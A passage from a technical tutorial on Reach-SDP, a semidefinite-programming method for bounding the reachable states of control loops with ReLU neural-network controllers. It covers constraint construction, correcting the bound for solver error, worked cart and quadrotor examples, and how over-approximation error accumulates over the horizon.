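Reach-SDP has only one state x, and each neuron contributes one point (zᵢ, yᵢ) on the graph of the ReLU. The slope bound applies to any two such points, even if the neurons are in different layers. The counterexample involves four points, two for each neuron, and bounding the slope within each pair does not limit the difference between the pairs in this way. The usual remedy for LipSDP is to drop the pairwise terms, as *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) does by keeping its multiplier matrix diagonal. Code adapted from a LipSDP implementation may therefore lack these terms, in which case its Reach-SDP bounds will be valid but looser than necessary.

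Both neurons in a pair must have the same activation function. The clip layers consist of ReLUs, so their neurons can be paired with the hidden neurons of a ReLU network but not with those of a tanh network.

For tanh, the slope constraint keeps its form, but y² = zy becomes the inequality zy ≥ y², so λ must be nonnegative. For a general activation function with slopes between α and β, the pairwise constraint is

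[(yᵢ − yⱼ) − α(zᵢ − zⱼ)] [β(zᵢ − zⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)] ≥ 0.

Fazlyab and colleagues list the sigmoid with slopes from 0 to 1. Pauli and colleagues give its true maximum slope, ¼, which makes the constraint tighter.

### One vector for the whole loop

The constraints so far use different variables. The set constraint involves x, the ReLU constraints involve z and y, and the new face involves x⁺. To add them up, Reach-SDP writes each one in terms of a single vector

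ξ = (x, y₁, …, y_L, q₁, q₂, 1).

Here y₁ to y_L are the outputs of the L hidden layers, and q₁ and q₂ are the outputs of the two clip layers. The neurons' inputs need no separate entries in ξ because each is a weighted sum of entries already there. In the published version of their paper, Hu and colleagues write the clip with plain ReLUs, in the form given earlier, so u = u_max − q₂.

Three matrices recover the variables of each constraint from ξ.

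- E_in ξ = (x, 1). This matrix selects the state and the final 1.
- E_mid ξ = (z, y, 1), where z and y collect the inputs and outputs of all the ReLUs. For a network with two hidden layers, weights Wₖ and biases βₖ, the part z consists of W₁x + β₁, W₂y₁ + β₂, W₃y₂ + β₃ − u_min and u_max − u_min − q₁. The part y consists of y₁, y₂, q₁ and q₂.
- E_out ξ = (x⁺, 1), where x⁺ = Ax − Bq₂ + Bu_max + c.

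For the cart, ξ has 2 + 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 20 entries. E_in and E_out are 3 × 20. E_mid is 35 × 20, with one row for each of the 17 ReLU inputs, one for each of the 17 ReLU outputs, and one for the constant 1.

The ReLU terms from the table fit into one matrix:

Q = [ 0, T, −ν ; T, −2T, ν + η ; −νᵀ, (ν + η)ᵀ, 0 ].

In Q, ν and η are vectors with one entry per neuron. T is the sum of a diagonal matrix with entries λᵢ and a term λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ for each pair of neurons, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying out (z, y, 1)ᵀQ(z, y, 1) gives twice the sum of the terms in the table. T need not be positive semidefinite, because the λᵢ may be negative, although Hu and colleagues describe it that way. Requiring T to be positive semidefinite in code would keep the bounds valid but could make them looser.

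The face a·x⁺ ≤ b has the matrix S = [ 0, a ; aᵀ, −2b ], because (x⁺, 1)ᵀS(x⁺, 1) = 2(a·x⁺ − b).

### The LMI and its proof

Define M_in = E_inᵀ P E_in, M_mid = E_midᵀ Q E_mid and M_out = E_outᵀ S E_out. All three are square matrices with one row for each entry of ξ. The condition that Reach-SDP gives to the solver is

M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

where ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The unknowns are the multipliers in P and Q and the offset b in S, and the left side is affine in all of them, as an LMI requires.

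If the LMI holds, the half-space a·x ≤ b contains every possible next state. To prove this, take any state x in R̄(t), run the network on it, and let ξ be the vector that results. Then:

1. ξᵀM_in ξ = (x, 1)ᵀP(x, 1) ≥ 0, because x lies in R̄(t).
2. ξᵀM_mid ξ = (z, y, 1)ᵀQ(z, y, 1) ≥ 0, because every pair (zᵢ, yᵢ) lies on the graph of the ReLU.
3. ξᵀ(M_in + M_mid + M_out)ξ ≤ 0, by the LMI.

Therefore ξᵀM_out ξ ≤ 0. The left side equals 2(a·x⁺ − b), so a·x⁺ ≤ b. This holds for every x in R̄(t), which contains R(t), so the half-space contains all of R(t+1).

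The LMI is a stronger condition than the proof needs, because it requires the inequality in step 3 to hold for every vector ξ, including those that no run of the network can produce. This makes the method conservative. If the LMI has no solution for some b, the bound may still be true.

In the one-neuron loop there is no clip, and ξ = (x, y, 1). With the multipliers found by hand for the upper bound, half of each matrix is

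½M_in = [ −¼, 0, 0 ; 0, 0, 0 ; 0, 0, ¼ ]

½M_mid = [ 0, 0, −¼ ; 0, 0, ¼ ; −¼, ¼, 0 ]

½M_out = [ 0, 0, ½ ; 0, 0, −¼ ; ½, −¼, −½ ]

and they add up to

[ −¼, 0, ¼ ; 0, 0, 0 ; ¼, 0, −¼ ].

The eigenvalues of the sum are −½, 0 and 0, so the LMI holds. The sum's quadratic form is −¼(1 − x)², the negative of the remainder in the identity for the upper bound. This example is a good first test for an implementation, which should return 0.5 for a = 1 and 1 for a = −1.

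For a bounded set, the LMI always has a solution if b is large enough. One solution uses a large multiplier for the set constraints and smaller positive multipliers λ for the layer equations, decreasing from each layer to the next. The quadratic part of the matrix is then negative definite, and raising b, which appears only in the bottom right corner, eventually makes the whole matrix negative definite. So if the solver reports infeasibility while b is still free, the cause is a bug or numerical trouble, not an unsafe loop.

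### Minimising the offset of each face

To get a polytope, the user chooses directions a₁, …, a_m, and the solver handles each one separately:

minimise bᵢ over P, Q and bᵢ, subject to M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0, with aᵢ and bᵢ in S.

R̄(t+1) is the intersection of the half-spaces aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ. Each face gets its own P and Q, since the best multipliers for one direction are usually poor for another. For example, in the one-neuron loop, the upper bound used y ≥ x while the lower bound used y² = xy. The m programs are independent, so they can run in parallel.

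For the cart, Hu and colleagues use eight directions, four along the axes and four along the diagonals, so six time steps require solving 48 semidefinite programs. Fixing the directions in advance keeps the problem linear in bᵢ, but poorly chosen directions give a loose polytope even if every offset is exact.

### Finding the smallest ellipsoid

For an ellipsoid, a single program finds the shape, size and position together. Let the new set contain all x⁺ with ‖Gx⁺ + g‖ ≤ 1, where G is now an unknown symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues and g is an unknown vector. The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to 1/det G. Minimising the volume is therefore the same as minimising −log det G, which is a convex function. (Hu and colleagues call this matrix A, but it has nothing to do with the A of the plant.)

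The matrix for the new set is

S = [ GᵀG, Gᵀg ; gᵀG, gᵀg − 1 ].

It contains products of unknowns, so the matrix inequality is no longer linear. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, removed these products for a single pass through a network, and the same step works for the loop. Let F be the matrix with Fξ = Gx⁺ + g, which is

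F = [ GA, 0, …, 0, −GB, G(Bu_max + c) + g ].

F is linear in G and g, because A, B, c and u_max are known. With e as the vector that has a 1 in its last entry and zeros elsewhere, M_out = FᵀF − eeᵀ, and the condition becomes

X + FᵀF ⪯ 0, with X = M_in + M_mid − eeᵀ.

Only FᵀF is nonlinear now. A standard result on Schur complements says that this condition is equivalent to

[ X, Fᵀ ; F, −I ] ⪯ 0,

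where I is the identity matrix. To see why, multiply the larger matrix on both sides by a vector (ξ, v), which gives ξᵀXξ + 2vᵀFξ − vᵀv. For a given ξ, this is largest at v = Fξ, where it equals ξᵀ(X + FᵀF)ξ. It is therefore nonpositive for all ξ and v exactly when ξᵀ(X + FᵀF)ξ is nonpositive for all ξ. The larger matrix contains F but no products of unknowns, so the problem is now a semidefinite program:

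minimise −log det G over P, Q, G and g, subject to [ X, Fᵀ ; F, −I ] ⪯ 0.

The centre of the resulting ellipsoid is −G⁻¹g, and the lengths of its half-axes are the reciprocals of the eigenvalues of G. Hu and colleagues call it the minimum-volume ellipsoid, but it is the smallest one that the chosen constraints can certify, and a smaller one may also contain R(t+1).

Hu and colleagues recommend ellipsoids for plants with many states, where good face directions for a polytope are hard to find. But an ellipsoid cannot match the corners of a reachable set.

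### How large the program is

With n_x states, n hidden neurons and n_u control inputs, the LMI for one face has n_x + n + 2n_u + 1 rows. The term 2n_u is the number of ReLUs in the clip. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairwise multipliers, where N = n + 2n_u is the total number of ReLUs.

| Loop | ReLUs with clip | Rows | Pairwise multipliers | All ReLU multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, hidden layers of 10 and 5 | 17 | 20 | 136 | 187 |
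| Cart, four hidden layers of 10 | 42 | 45 | 861 | 987 |
| Quadrotor, two hidden layers of 32 | 70 | 77 | 2,415 | 2,625 |

The smaller cart network appears in the preprint of the Reach-SDP paper and the larger one in the published version by Hu and colleagues. Some matrix sizes in the preprint are inconsistent. In places the row count omits the clip neurons, and the size of S is given as 2n_x + 1 instead of n_x + 1. Code based on the preprint should use the sizes above. For an ellipsoid, the Schur complement adds n_x rows, for a total of 83 rows for the quadrotor.

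Pairs account for most of the unknowns, and doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Leaving some pairs out is always safe, because it amounts to setting their multipliers to zero. Keeping only pairs within the same layer reduces their number from 136 to 55 for the smaller cart network and from 2,415 to 998 for the quadrotor. However, Fazlyab and colleagues argue that coupling neurons in different layers is especially useful for deep networks, so dropping those pairs may loosen the bounds.

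### Fixing neurons that never switch

The ReLU constraints in the table hold for every input, but they only have to hold for states in R̄(t). Passing intervals through the layers gives a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's input z over that set. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and y = z, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off and y = 0.

Fazlyab and colleagues use this to remove the sign constraints on some of the multipliers. For a neuron that is always on, y ≥ z becomes an equation, so ν may have either sign. The negative ν that gave a false bound for the one-neuron loop would be valid if x started in [0, 1]. Likewise, η may have either sign for a neuron that is always off, and λᵢⱼ may have either sign for a pair of neurons that are both always on or both always off.

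Removing such neurons from the program works at least as well. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) deletes neurons that are always off and replaces those that are always on with their inputs. This also shrinks the matrix. If 6 of the cart's 15 hidden neurons never switched, the matrix would have 14 rows instead of 20, and the program would have 55 pairs instead of 136. For neurons that do switch, the paper adds (z − l)(u − z) ≥ 0 and a similar constraint for the output. These bounds depend on R̄(t), so a closed-loop analysis has to recompute them at every step. Bounds from an earlier set could make the result false.

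### Stronger coupling between ReLUs

The pairwise slope constraint can be split into two stronger ones. Because y² = zy for each neuron,

(yᵢ − yⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)² = yᵢ(yⱼ − zⱼ) + yⱼ(yᵢ − zᵢ).

Each product on the right is nonnegative, so each can have its own multiplier. The same reasoning gives yᵢyⱼ ≥ 0 and (yᵢ − zᵢ)(yⱼ − zⱼ) ≥ 0, so each pair has four constraints instead of one.

*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives all the quadratic constraints without linear or constant terms that a layer of n ReLUs satisfies. A matrix belongs to this set if it passes 2ⁿ tests, one for each on-off pattern. Each test checks whether a certain matrix is copositive, meaning its quadratic form is nonnegative for every vector with nonnegative entries. The paper also proves that only two functions satisfy every constraint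 in the set, the ReLU and its mirror image min(0, z). Reach-SDP excludes the mirror image with its linear constraint y ≥ 0.

The complete set is too large to use directly, because the cart's 17 ReLUs alone would need 131,072 copositivity tests. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore use a subset that an SDP can handle, accepting a matrix as copositive if it is the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and one with nonnegative entries. They illustrate the improvement only on small academic examples.

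Khalife and colleagues make this practical for larger networks by coupling ReLUs in blocks of limited size. They suggest grouping neurons with similar incoming weights, which are close to the identical neurons in the example above. They tested the approach on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, and measured the width of the interval computed for each output. For the first output, the averages over the networks were:

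| Constraints | Width | Solver time per bound |
|---|---|---|
| Each ReLU separately, with interval bounds | 182.2 | 8.3 s |
| Blocks of up to 10 ReLUs added | 128.2 | 239 s |
| Tighter bounds on neuron inputs added | 93.1 | 258 s, plus the time to compute the bounds |

The tighter bounds come from computing a polytope around the outputs of each hidden layer with the same kind of SDP, then using linear programs to bound the inputs of the next layer. Coupling and tighter bounds together cut the width roughly in half. Coupling alone narrowed it by 30 percent but took 29 times as long as solving without it. For a loop with a network of this size, solving 48 SDPs one after another would take about three hours with coupling and seven minutes without.

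### Constraints fitted to a bounded range

For smooth activation functions, Khalife and colleagues fit constraints to a bounded range of inputs. They solve a convex quadratic program to find a quadratic function that is positive at sample points on the graph and negative at sample points off it. Because the samples cover only part of the graph, they then verify each candidate over the whole range by writing it as a combination of squares and known constraints. Tanh is not a polynomial, so they verify its constraints on polynomial approximations with proven error bounds. For inputs between −20 and 20, this gives eight fitted constraints, plus the simple bound 1 − y² ≥ 0.

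They compared these nine fitted constraints with two generic ones, zy ≥ y² and 1 − y² ≥ 0, on 27 network architectures with 100 random networks each. The generic constraints gave output intervals that were 38.7 to 94.8 percent wider, but took 40 to 95 percent less time. On the largest architecture, with 40 inputs and six layers of 64 neurons, the computation took an average of 378 seconds with the fitted constraints and 17.6 seconds with the generic ones. The comparison probably overstates what Reach-SDP would gain from the fitted constraints, because the generic set did not include the pairwise slope constraints.

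ReLUs do not need fitted constraints, since y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = zy already describe each neuron exactly. Fitted constraints are more promising for the clip. Khalife and colleagues also derived five constraints for clipping a value to between −1 and 1, verified for inputs from −5 to 5. With these, a clip would add one row per control input instead of two, but the network's raw output would have to stay within the verified range.

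All their neural network tests were single passes through a network, with no plant in the loop. In a closed loop, a tighter set at one step also gives tighter neuron bounds at the next. The improvement could therefore grow over the horizon, but their experiments do not measure this.

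## Running the method over several steps and checking the result

The programs for one time step take a set of current states and compute a set that contains every possible next state. Reach-SDP covers a whole horizon by using each computed set as the set of current states for the next step.

### The recursion and its proof

For polytopes the procedure is:

1. Start with R̄(0) = X₀ and check that X₀ does not overlap Avoid(0).
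2. Build the constraints for R̄(t) and insert the plant's A, B and c for step t.
3. For each direction aᵢ, solve the semidefinite program for the smallest offset bᵢ.
4. Check the solver's answer and raise bᵢ if necessary, as explained below.
5. Let R̄(t+1) contain all x with aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ for every i, and check that it does not overlap Avoid(t+1).
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 up to R̄(N), and check that R̄(N) lies in the goal set.

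For ellipsoids, a single program replaces the loop over directions in step 3.

Every R̄(t) contains R(t), by induction. At t = 0 the two sets are equal. If R̄(t) contains R(t), then

R(t+1) = f(R(t)) ⊆ f(R̄(t)) ⊆ R̄(t+1).

The first inclusion holds because adding starting states cannot remove successors. The second is what the LMI proves for one step.

In the one-neuron loop x⁺ = x − ½ReLU(x), the recursion starting from [−1, 1] gives [−1, 0.5], [−1, 0.25], [−1, 0.125] and so on, all of which are exact. For most loops, however, R̄(t) contains states the loop cannot reach. The next step has to cover the successors of those states too, so the excess usually grows over the horizon.

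If a computed set overlaps the avoid set, the later sets are still valid, because the induction never uses the safety test. A run that fails the safety test at step 3, for example, is still worth finishing, since the later sets may be enough to prove that the loop ends in the goal.

### Testing a set against the goal and the avoid set

Suppose the goal set is a polytope with faces Gⱼ·x ≤ gⱼ. R̄(N) lies inside it if, for every j, the largest value of Gⱼ·x over R̄(N) is at most gⱼ. When R̄(N) is a polytope, one linear program per face of the goal set finds that value. If Gⱼ is also one of the directions aᵢ, checking that bᵢ ≤ gⱼ is enough. The cart's goal is a box, so checking it takes four comparisons. Checking the track and speed limits takes four more at each step.

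An obstacle in the middle of the state space needs a different test. If the obstacle is a polytope, a linear program can check whether any point satisfies the inequalities of both the obstacle and the computed reachable set. If no such point exists, there are nonnegative weights with which the inequalities add up to a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. These weights prove that the two sets do not intersect, and the proof can be checked by hand or in exact arithmetic.

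The largest value of a·x over the ellipsoid {x : ‖Gx + g‖ ≤ 1} is −a·G⁻¹g + ‖G⁻¹a‖. To check whether the ellipsoid intersects a convex obstacle, we minimise ‖Gx + g‖ over the obstacle. The two sets are disjoint exactly when the minimum exceeds 1.

An empty set passes all of these tests, because it lies in any goal and overlaps nothing. A sign error in a face can easily produce an empty set, so the code should check that each R̄(t) contains at least one simulated state.

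### The cart experiment

Hu and colleagues trained the cart's network on 2,420 state-action pairs from an MPC law with a ten-step horizon and equal weights on position, velocity and acceleration. They solved the semidefinite programs in MATLAB with the modelling tool CVX and the solver Mosek.

The initial rectangle and the goal are the same as in the earlier reach-avoid test. The 48 programs cover eight face directions, (±1, 0), (0, ±1), ±(1, 1) and ±(1, −1), at each of the six steps. The diagonal directions suit this plant because, for example, p + v is the cart's position one second later if the motor stays off.

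In the paper's plot, the computed sets fit closely around the exact ones, stay above the speed limit of −1 and end inside the goal. The paper does not list the offsets, so finding the margin requires solving the programs again. Everett and colleagues later re-ran a double-integrator example of this kind to compare Reach-SDP with their linear-programming method, Reach-LP.

The published version of the paper has a harder example with the same plant and the same number of samples:

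| | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 10 and 5 | four of 10 |
| Initial positions | 2.5 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Initial velocities | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Position limits | −5 to 5 | −5 to 5 |
| Velocity limits | −1 to 1 | −5 to 5 |
| Goal, both coordinates | −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Steps | 6 | 6 |

Hu and colleagues report success here too, but this example leaves no margin at the end of the track. If the cart starts at the corner of the initial set with position 4 and velocity 1.5, full braking brings it to 4 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 5 after one step, with velocity 0.5. Full braking again leaves it at 5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 5. Any valid upper bound on the position is therefore at least 5 at both steps, so even the smallest upward correction for solver error puts it over the limit. If the bound exceeded the limit by a few millionths, a plot would not show it. A rigorous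 check of this example should use a slightly higher limit, such as 5.001, or a smaller initial set.

### The quadrotor experiment

The second example is the quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Its controls are the pitch θ, the roll φ and the thrust τ. The accelerations along the three axes are

g tan θ, −g tan φ and τ − g, where g = 9.81 m/s².

The tangents make the plant nonlinear in θ and φ. Hu and colleagues avoid this by using tan θ and tan φ as the control inputs, which makes the plant exactly linear, with the constant −g included in c. Each angle is limited to ±20 degrees. Since the tangent increases over that range, each input still has its own separate limits, at about ±0.364. The network outputs the tangents, and an arctangent recovers the angles to send to the aircraft.

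With a step of 0.1 s, each axis behaves like the cart with a shorter step. If s is the acceleration along the axis, then

p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.1 v(t) + 0.005 s(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.1 s(t).

Hu and colleagues discretise the plant with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method. This is normally an approximation, but it is exact for this linear plant when the inputs stay constant during each step.

The network has two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs and was trained on 4,531 samples of an MPC law with a 30-step horizon. The initial ellipsoid is centred at positions (4.7, 4.7, 3) and velocities (0.95, 0, 0). The aircraft must be in the box [3.7, 4.1] × [2.5, 3.5] × [1.2, 2.6] after one second, and until then every position must stay between −5 and 5 and every velocity between −1 and 1. One second is ten steps, and each step requires one semidefinite program to compute one ellipsoid. Hu and colleagues report that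 their sets verify the specification.

### The quadrotor's limits contradict its goal

The second position coordinate p_y starts at 4.65 or more and must be at most 3.5 one second later. At 1 m/s, the aircraft can only reach 3.65 in that time, so no controller can satisfy both the velocity limits and the goal.

In reality the aircraft falls further short, because it starts nearly at rest along this axis and its horizontal acceleration is at most 9.81 × 0.364 = 3.57 m/s². From the centre of the initial set, it can reach about 3.84 within the speed limit. Reaching 3.5 would require a speed above 1.5 m/s.

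The first coordinate, p_x, has the same problem. It starts at 4.7, moving away from the goal at 0.95 m/s, so the aircraft has to brake and turn back. It gets no lower than about 4.23, which is above the goal's upper limit of 4.1.

The MPC settings support the same conclusion. The MPC law requires the aircraft to be at the origin after 30 steps, or three seconds. At the printed velocity limit of 1 m/s, the aircraft can move at most 3 m along each axis in that time, but the centre of the initial set is 4.7 m from the origin along two axes. The MPC problem would therefore have no solution there, and no training sample could come from that region.

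The published version repeats the preprint's limits and goal, and its plot marks only the limit p_x ≤ 5. Most likely the experiment did not enforce the velocity limits, although a misprint in the limits or the goal would also explain the numbers. The theorem behind the method is unaffected. But no sound method can prove a false property, so the experiment is evidence only that the plotted ellipsoids reach the goal and satisfy p_x ≤ 5.

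This kind of arithmetic takes a few minutes and is worth doing before any analysis. The cart in the preprint passes this check, because accelerations of −1, −0.25, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 bring it from position 3 and velocity 0.25 to rest at position −0.125 without exceeding the speed limit.

### Correcting the bound for solver error

A solver works in floating-point arithmetic and stops once its errors fall below a tolerance. At the smallest possible b, the largest eigenvalue of the LMI matrix is exactly zero, so a tiny error can make it positive. The LMI then fails, and the solver's solution does not strictly prove the bound.

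A small increase in b restores the proof. Let M = M_in + M_mid + M_out be the matrix built from the solver's answer, and suppose its largest eigenvalue is ε > 0. For every vector ξ we still have ξᵀMξ ≤ ε‖ξ‖². If ξ comes from a real run of the network, the terms for the current set and the neurons are nonnegative, so

2(a·x⁺ − b) = ξᵀM_out ξ ≤ ε‖ξ‖².

The last entry of ξ is 1. If R bounds the length of the rest, which consists of the state and the outputs of all ReLUs, then ‖ξ‖² ≤ 1 + R² and

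a·x⁺ ≤ b + ε(1 + R²)/2.

With ε = 10⁻⁷ and R² = 50, the correction is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶. Passing intervals through the layers, starting from R̄(t), gives a suitable R.

The one-neuron loop, whose exact upper bound is 0.5, illustrates the correction. Suppose the solver returns the correct multipliers but b = 0.4999999, which is too small. The largest eigenvalue of M is then 10⁻⁷. Since x lies between −1 and 1 and y between 0 and 1, ‖ξ‖² is at most 3. Adding the correction of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ raises the bound to 0.50000005, which is valid.

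Multipliers with the wrong sign need attention first. A solver may return ν = −10⁻⁹ where ν has to be nonnegative, and the proof above does not allow for that. The order of the checks matters:

1. Set every multiplier that has to be nonnegative but came out negative to zero. The multipliers λᵢ of the equations y² = zy may keep either sign.
2. Rebuild M from these multipliers and the original network weights, without the modelling tool.
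3. Compute ε. If it is positive, add the correction to b.
4. Use the corrected b as the face of R̄(t+1) before starting the next step.

A multiplier of −0.1 is too far below zero to be a rounding error and suggests that the code is missing a constraint or the solve failed. Skipping the last item breaks the induction, because the next semidefinite program would start from a set that may be slightly too small.

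For an ellipsoid, the same argument gives ‖Gx⁺ + g‖² ≤ 1 + ε(1 + R²). Dividing G and g by the square root of the right-hand side enlarges the ellipsoid just enough to contain every x⁺ that satisfies this bound.

The multipliers and offsets together are the proof, and checking them does not require an SDP solver. For the cart in the preprint, they total about 10,200 numbers, which an engineer can store with the safety case for someone else to check.

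The proof assumes the network is evaluated in exact arithmetic. If rounding in the deployed controller changes u by at most δ, the bound for each face must increase by |a·B| δ.

### Why the solver's own report is not enough

In *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, Jansson, Chaykin and Keil derive a general version of this correction. They multiply the violation of the LMI by the number of rows and by a bound on the eigenvalues of the unknown matrix in the dual problem. In Reach-SDP that matrix can be ξξᵀ, which has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so multiplying by the number of rows is unnecessary. This makes the correction 20 times smaller for the cart, which has 20 rows.

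They also show that a solver can report normal termination when its answer is wrong. In one problem with a matrix of only three rows, the exact minimum is 0, but the solver SDPT3 returned values near −0.99 and reported normal termination. They then ran SDPT3 on 85 standard test problems. Of these, 32 were ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the data can make them infeasible, and SDPT3 gave no warning on 27 of the 32.

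On the same test problems, computing the type of bound that Reach-SDP needs took a median of 4.5 percent of the solver's time. Computing a bound from the other side took 2.4 times as long as the solver. That second bound would show how much lower b could go, which helps in judging conservatism, but soundness doesn't depend on it.

The solver's answer can be far from the best one even when ε is small. Sremac, Woerdeman and Wolkowicz (2019), in *Error Bounds and Singularity Degree in Semidefinite Programming*, point out that a proposed solution can be quite poor even when it violates the optimality conditions only slightly. *Radial-type error bounds for semidefinite feasibility problems without strict feasibility* (2026) derives error bounds in which the violation appears under repeated square roots. After three square roots, a violation of 10⁻⁸ becomes 0.1. The safety proof remains valid with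 a poor answer, though the result is less tight, because the correction uses only the violation itself and the size of ξ, not the distance to an exact solution.

### Making the check itself rigorous

The eigenvalue ε is also computed in floating point, so it has some rounding error. For a matrix with 20 rows and entries up to 1,000, this error is around 10⁻¹², which is negligible beside 10⁻⁷. The error matters when the multipliers are huge, which can happen if the initial set has no width in some direction, for example because the cart starts at exactly zero velocity. The best bound may then require an infinitely large multiplier, as with the two identical neurons earlier. Widening the set slightly is sound and usually fixes the problem.

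*Synthesizing Invariant Clusters for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming*, a 2019 paper on proving properties of software, lists three options for when a proof must be fully rigorous: solving with validated error bounds, checking the answer symbolically afterwards, and solving in exact arithmetic from the start. The last works only for small problems.

Checking afterwards suits Reach-SDP well because floating-point numbers are fractions, so a computer can build M and test it without rounding. *Sharper and Simpler Nonlinear Interpolants for Program Verification* (2017) does this with principal minors, the determinants of the submatrices left after deleting the same rows and columns. A symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue exactly when all its principal minors are nonnegative. The cart's matrix has more than a million principal minors, but we can avoid computing them all by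 choosing ε slightly larger than the computed eigenvalue. Then εI − M has only positive eigenvalues, which we can prove by checking that the determinants of its 20 upper-left blocks are positive.

In other applications, exact checks can fail because the semidefinite program is degenerate. Monniaux (2009), in *Fatal Degeneracy in the Semidefinite Programming Approach*, shows that a common way of proving polynomial inequalities generally leads to degenerate programs that numerical methods have trouble solving. Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata (2024), in *Certifying Solutions of Degenerate Semidefinite Programs*, deal with LMIs whose only solutions contain irrational numbers, so no rounded answer can satisfy them exactly.

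Reach-SDP avoids both difficulties when the current set is bounded. For any b above the smallest certifiable value, some multipliers make M strictly negative definite, and M stays negative definite if they change slightly. The user can require such multipliers by replacing M ⪯ 0 with M ⪯ −δI for a small δ > 0. This loosens the bound slightly, but the solver's answer will usually satisfy the original LMI without correction.

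*VSDP* (Härter, Jansson and Lange, 2012) is a MATLAB toolbox that computes rigorous bounds and accounts for all rounding errors. *ValidSDP* (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2023) checks solver output inside the proof assistant Coq, but for polynomial inequalities, not control loops. Martin-Dorel and Roux describe validation in exact fractions as simple but computationally demanding, and they use floating-point computations instead.

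### Simulation as a test of the code

None of these checks detects a wrong weight matrix or a missing bias, because the LMI then holds for a different loop. Simulation often detects these errors, because every simulated state at step t must lie in R̄(t). A single state outside R̄(t) by more than rounding error proves that something is wrong.

Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, gives an example of a false result returned without warning. A small program starts with a point (x₁, x₂) in a disc of radius 1.5 and repeatedly replaces x₁ by x₁x₂ and then x₂ by −x₁. An optimisation procedure returned a polynomial inequality that was supposed to hold after every pass, but it fails at about (−1.59, 1.59), which the program reaches from (1.06, 1.06) in three passes.

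The simulation is a stronger test if it runs the deployed controller code and computes the clip with ordinary minimum and maximum operations, because a simulation built from the same matrices as the LMI would repeat any errors in them. To strengthen the test further, it should also start from states throughout R̄(t), including the corners, and check that each state lands in R̄(t+1) after one step. The one-step proof covers all of R̄(t), but trajectories from X₀ may never come near its corners.

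The same runs give an estimate of how conservative the bounds are. For each face, the true maximum of aᵢ·x at a given step lies between the largest value among the simulated states and bᵢ. Better constraints can therefore lower bᵢ by at most the gap between these two values. A large gap means that either the bound is loose or the simulation missed the worst states.

### When verification fails

A failed test neither proves nor disproves the property. Failures are common, since existing tools are often "overly conservative, or too slow", as Shen and Chou (2026) write in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*. Before changing the method, it helps to check the specification by hand, as for the quadrotor. It also helps to check the solver's status and the size of the corrections, because a failure by 10⁻⁶ may be purely numerical.

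The next step is to search for a real violation. The face that crosses the limit shows what to search for. If the bound on the cart's speed is too large at step 3, the search can start from the simulated run with the highest speed at that step and adjust its initial state to increase the speed further. If a run breaks the limit, the violation is real, and the controller or the specification has to change.

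Suppose the speed limit is 1, the computed bound is 1.04, and no simulated run exceeds the limit. If the fastest simulated cart reaches 0.8, the bound is probably above the limit because of over-approximation, and a tighter analysis has a good chance of proving that the cart stays within the limit. If the fastest cart reaches 0.999, even a very tight analysis may fail, and retraining the controller with a larger margin may be more sensible than spending days on computation.

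For a small network, an exact calculation can show where the looseness comes from. A mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns may only be 0 or 1, can represent whether each ReLU is on or off and find the exact smallest bᵢ for the same R̄(t). If this is close to the value from Reach-SDP, the looseness comes from R̄(t), which already contains too many unreachable states, rather than from the constraints on the neurons. Hu and colleagues caution that such programs scale poorly with the size of the network and with the size and dimension of the initial set.

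Hybrid zonotopes, which are sets described by both continuous and binary variables, can make the whole analysis exact. A single one can represent a finite union of polytopes. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) uses them to compute the exact set of states from which a loop with a ReLU controller reaches a given target set. If the target is the avoid set, every computed state that lies in X₀ is a genuine counterexample, and if there are none, the loop avoids the set at that step. The binary variables bring back the on-off patterns that Reach-SDP was designed to avoid, so this is mainly an option for small networks and short horizons.

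A failed run may still prove part of the property. If only R̄(5) crosses the speed limit, the cart provably stays within the limit at every other step. If R̄(6) is too large to fit inside the goal set but none of the computed sets touches the avoid set, the run has proved that the cart is safe but not that it reaches the goal.

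## Why the error grows over the horizon and how to reduce it

When a run fails because a computed set is too large, the excess has usually built up over several steps. It has three sources:

- Activation error. The LMI treats the network loosely, so the certified offset of a face can lie beyond the true maximum.
- Shape error. R̄(t+1) has only the prescribed faces. Even if every offset is exact, the corners between the faces can contain states the loop cannot reach.
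- Lost history. R̄(t) is a list of inequalities, with no record of which initial state leads to which point.

Discarding the history of earlier states adds no error if R̄(t) is exact, because the next state depends only on the current one. Otherwise, the extra states that activation and shape errors add to R̄(t) become starting states for the next step, and the error builds up. Control theorists call this the wrapping effect.

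### Boxes around a rotating square

A plant without a controller shows the shape error on its own. Suppose it turns every state by 45° about the origin at each step:

x₁(t+1) = (x₁(t) − x₂(t))/√2

x₂(t+1) = (x₁(t) + x₂(t))/√2

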